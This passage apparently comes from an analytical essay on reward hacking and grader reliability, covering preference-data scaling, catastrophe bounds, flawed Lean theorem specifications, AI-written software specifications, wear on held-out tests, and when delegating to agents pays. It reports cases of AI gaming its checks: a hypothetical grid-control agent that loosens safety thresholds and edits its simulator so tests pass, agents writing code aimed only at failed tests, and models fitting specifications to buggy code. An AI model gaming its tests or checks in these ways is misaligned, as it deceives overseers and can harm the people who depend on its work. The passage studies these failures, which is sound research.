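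For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different, while a curve based on √M explained 80% and a straight line in M explained 57%. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, the predicted curve fit significantly better than all three alternatives. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, although the fit was slightly looser.

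The experiment supports the claim that additional preference data has steeply diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the numbers in the table. Drawing 8,192 samples applies about 8 nats of optimization, so the experiment never reached the 13 nats that its largest dataset might support. Each curve also had a free intercept and slope, so the fits tested the law's shape but not its constants. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

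The test also used new answers that had not appeared in any comparison. If the qualities of answers were independent, the comparisons would have provided no information about these new ones, and the proxies could not have improved the selection. They did improve it, because a reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones. The selection model represents this generalization only through the fraction p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure. A reward model that generalizes well might need far fewer than 243 million comparisons to make 20 nats useful.

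### When most outcomes are worse than the starting point

In the selection model, an answer that nobody compared is on average as good as one from the starting policy, so choosing it by mistake does no harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a case in which most outcomes a capable system could bring about are much worse than the status quo. In their example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This may cause a catastrophic blackout, which an incompetent agent could hardly have caused.

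They ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain for a system to pursue it safely without limit. The minimum is

information ≥ D / a,

where a is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse relative to the safety threshold. Suppose that outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, that anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and that pursuing an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so people would have to make more than two billion of them.

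This bound also relies on independence. An extension of the theorem groups outcomes that are equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. Preferences that follow general rules, such as never editing the simulator, could require much less information. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it. They worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, so displacement would continue indefinitely.

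Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. As long as the options available at the start differ in quality, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will together improve on the starting point, however little information people provide. The theorem about catastrophe applies only to a fixed objective. They suggest that a system could instead keep learning people's preferences while it operates, which would add information as its capabilities grow.

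### Proof checkers and faulty specifications

A proof checker seems to avoid this contest, because its accuracy doesn't depend on how many judgements people supply. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. A sound kernel will reject every invalid proof, however many a model submits.

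However, the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that the kernel cannot catch a mistake in the specification, which consists of that statement and the definitions it depends on. Such mistakes are easy to make. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without causing an error message.

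Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a proof of the defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a demonstration that its assumptions contradict each other. Copies of the same problem count several times, and just over half of the proven defects came from one benchmark, so these figures are not error rates.

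Some defects make a problem impossible, and others make it too easy. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, two proving systems that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both kinds of defect in a popular set of competition problems. Sixteen were unprovable as written, and others were so simplified that a system could get full credit for proving much less than the original problem required.

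A proving system called Aristotle exposed an error of this second sort in the formal version of Problem 124, one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the intended problem remained unsolved. This is the familiar proxy failure, with the formal statement as the proxy. A suspiciously easy proof can bring such a failure to light by giving people a reason to reread the statement.

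### How well experts specify theorems

Careful experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers in a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In 7 other cases, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one.

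An error rate of 22% after expert review is high for a grader valued for its certainty. Most of these theorems were also among the easiest in the journal to state in Lean, because Lean's mathematics library already contained every definition they needed. A larger collection of 3,604 formal conjectures had also needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

Browning and colleagues fixed the errors before releasing the statements. In the following weeks, outside teams submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them, and nobody has reported another faulty statement. This is some evidence that the audits worked, because a team searching for a proof has a good chance of noticing if a statement is false or trivial. But a statement only slightly weaker than the published theorem could still escape notice.

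### When AI writes the specification

A theorem begins with a precise statement in words, whereas a software task usually begins with a vague bug report. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off a histogram at the edge. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification with an enormous box.

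The researchers gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions and measured how often its patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The bug report and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

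The ranges cover three verification systems. A correct specification removed about two thirds of the failures, and the location it reveals explains only part of this reduction. But the agent gained nothing from writing its own specification. When its only task was to write specifications, an average of 56% of them passed an audit by language models. The usual fault was a form of rubric omission, in which the specification described some of the affected functions correctly but left the others unconstrained.

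The system that wrote the correct specifications could see the human fix and the hidden tests, which a programmer's agent would not have, and it used the tests to decide how strict to be. Checks by Ma, Mikek and colleagues kept nearly all of the specifications from giving away the fix, but a specification could still reveal which behaviour the tests would examine. The verifiers also can't process all of the repositories' Python code directly, so they check a model of the changed code, with assumptions about the functions it calls. The evidence that this model matches the real program comes from testing and language-model auditors.

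A language model can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that language models wrote for incorrect programs. Most of the faulty specifications caused verification to fail, which at least warns the user. But some let the incorrect program pass, and in over half of these cases (82% for GPT-5.5) the model had fitted the specification to the program's behaviour instead of the stated requirement.

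In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) give an example from their work at Oracle Labs. A Java function had to turn text into a number, using one type for whole numbers and another for decimals. The AI's patch always produced a decimal, and the specification that the AI had written required exactly that. The patch therefore met the specification, and it passed the tests because they tried only 4.5, but it was wrong for whole numbers. Chandramohan and colleagues conclude that a person has to correct either the patch or the specification.

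Exact checking therefore removes one source of error completely, but the specification can still be wrong. This can still be a large improvement, because a specification is often shorter than the program it governs, people can review it once and reuse it, and a policy can't make the checker accept a false proof, however long it searches. But exact checking doesn't help with the refund fix until someone specifies that the money goes back to the original card.

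### How held-out measures wear out

People can detect a faulty specification or an exploited grader by measuring the results another way, such as with held-out tests or a human audit. But a measure stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to train or select systems. For example, a developer who tries many versions and releases the one with the best held-out score has used that score as a grader.

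Suppose a held-out suite contains 500 tasks and a developer has 100 versions of a model, each of which would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run. Luck typically moves each score about 2.2 percentage points up or down. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 100 will score about 65.5%, and the best of 10,000 would score about 68.4%. Either winner would score about 60% on a fresh set of tasks.

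This kind of wear grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. It is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and choosing the top version does no harm when the versions really are equal. Aouad and colleagues trace the √K in their law to research on the same selection bias in data analysis.

A test suite stops being a reliable measure much sooner if the developer sees the result of each task. Choosing one version out of 100 reveals less than 7 bits of information about the suite, while a full list of passes and failures can reveal up to 500 bits. With that list, a developer or an agent can write code that handles only the failed tasks. The compiler that stored the answers to its visible tests is the extreme case. A public suite can also leak into training data. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.2 reproduced details of its solutions.

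The same applies to human auditors. If their verdicts become the reward, the policy learns to satisfy them, and the audit stops being an independent check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that policies, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or declines. They recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the policy, so that a rising score doesn't count as evidence that the grader works.

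Developers can keep a test suite useful for longer by hiding its tasks, looking only at total scores, and using the suite only for a few important decisions. Eventually they must write new tasks. Independent measurement therefore still requires human work, but it may require far less than grading every output would.

### Whether graders or policies gain faster

The abilities that help a policy exploit a grader also help a model grade. If policies and graders improve together, the outcome depends on which gains more from each advance.

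Several experiments suggest that graders can keep pace with optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models lowered β, and a larger policy did not exploit a given grader sooner. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one. Browning and colleagues' audits show a similar advance in writing specifications, with models from 2026 finding errors that specialists had missed.

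*SWE-Proof* points the other way. Claude Opus 4.8 could fix 85% of the bugs, judged by the tests, but only 56% of its specifications passed the audit, and writing them didn't improve its patches. The two percentages measure different tasks, so they can't show exactly how large the gap is, but the model was clearly better at writing code than at defining what the code should do. The specifications it could use to grade itself were also least reliable where it most needed them, failing the audit on 92% of the tasks it didn't solve, compared with 51% of the tasks it did.

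Much of the graders' success also came from information that the policy lacked rather than from greater ability. The language models that audited the Annals statements had the original papers, and mathematicians reviewed their findings. The auditors in *SWE-Proof* could compare each patch with the human fix, and Lu and colleagues' online repairs relied on reference solutions. These advantages don't disappear when the policy becomes more capable, but they exist only where somebody has already done the task or written down what counts as success. On new work, a grader built from the same model as the policy has no such advantage, and it may share the policy's mistakes, as the Oracle specification did.

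These experiments can't show whether graders keep pace with optimization, because each one either improves the grader or the policy while holding the other fixed, or studies a single generation of models. A direct test would use each of several generations as both grader and policy, apply the same optimization pressure every time, and have people measure the gap between the grader's scores and their own judgments. If the gap shrank from one generation to the next, graders would be improving faster than policies' ability to exploit them under those conditions.

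### When delegation pays

A person who delegates work doesn't need a perfect grader. She needs enough of the accepted work to be correct. Let V be the value of a correct result and L the loss from accepting a wrong one. Leaving aside the cost of running the agent and the tests, delegation pays when the share of passing work that is correct exceeds

L / (V + L).

If accepting correct work gains 100 and accepting wrong work loses 300, accepted work must be correct 75% of the time to break even. Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time and its tests accept every correct solution. The table shows 1,000 solutions under two false-positive rates.

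| False-positive rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 70 | 81% | +9,000 |
| 20% | 300 | 140 | 68% | −12,000 |

Doubling the false-positive rate reverses the decision, although the tests still catch four out of five wrong solutions. The break-even false-positive rate is 14.3%. An agent that learned to exploit the tests could push the rate above that without any visible sign of a problem, because the pass rate would go up.

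The agent's ability matters as much as the grader's. For a given V and L, the highest false-positive rate at which delegation breaks even depends on how often the agent is right.

| Share of the agent's solutions that are correct | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 75% or more | Any |

Training can make the grader less reliable and still leave the person relying on it better off, because on a fixed set of tasks a more capable agent produces fewer wrong solutions for the grader to catch. If training doubles the false-positive rate from 10% to 20% but also raises the share of correct solutions from 30% to 46%, 81% of accepted work is correct, the same as before.

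As an agent improves, people tend to give it harder work, on which it may again be right only 30% or 5% of the time. Whether graders keep pace depends partly on what work people choose to delegate. Someone who measures the grader on each new kind of work before delegating it controls how fast the grader has to improve.

The share of accepted patches that must be correct also depends on the cost of a wrong one. If a wrong patch costs 150 because the shop can quickly undo it, 60% is enough, and delegation is worthwhile even with the weaker tests. If a wrong patch could cost 10,000, the threshold rises to 99%, and the tests can accept no more than about one in 230 wrong solutions. If the person could instead do the work herself and earn 40 per task after subtracting the value of her time, 85% of accepted patches must be correct for each to be worth as much on average.

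Real figures can fall on either side of such a threshold. In *SWE-Proof*, auditors looked for inputs on which Claude's passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. They found such inputs for about 32% of the patches, leaving 68% with no known fault, which is too few for delegation to pay at a loss of 300. However, a patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. In Wang, Pradel and Liu's data, the share of wrong patches ranges from 11% to about 31%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Delegation would pay at 11% but lose money at 31%.

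A random audit can estimate the share of accepted patches that are correct in a person's own work. If the true share is 81%, closely checking 200 patches gives an estimate within about 5 percentage points, which is just enough to tell 81% from 75%. The sample size is the same whether the agent writes 2,000 or 200,000 patches a month, so this form of human checking doesn't have to grow with the amount of delegated work. The person does have to repeat the audit when the model, the tests or the type of work changes, and keep the results out of training. The auditor must also know what the shop wants, since only someone who knows the rule about the original card would mark the store-credit patch as wrong.
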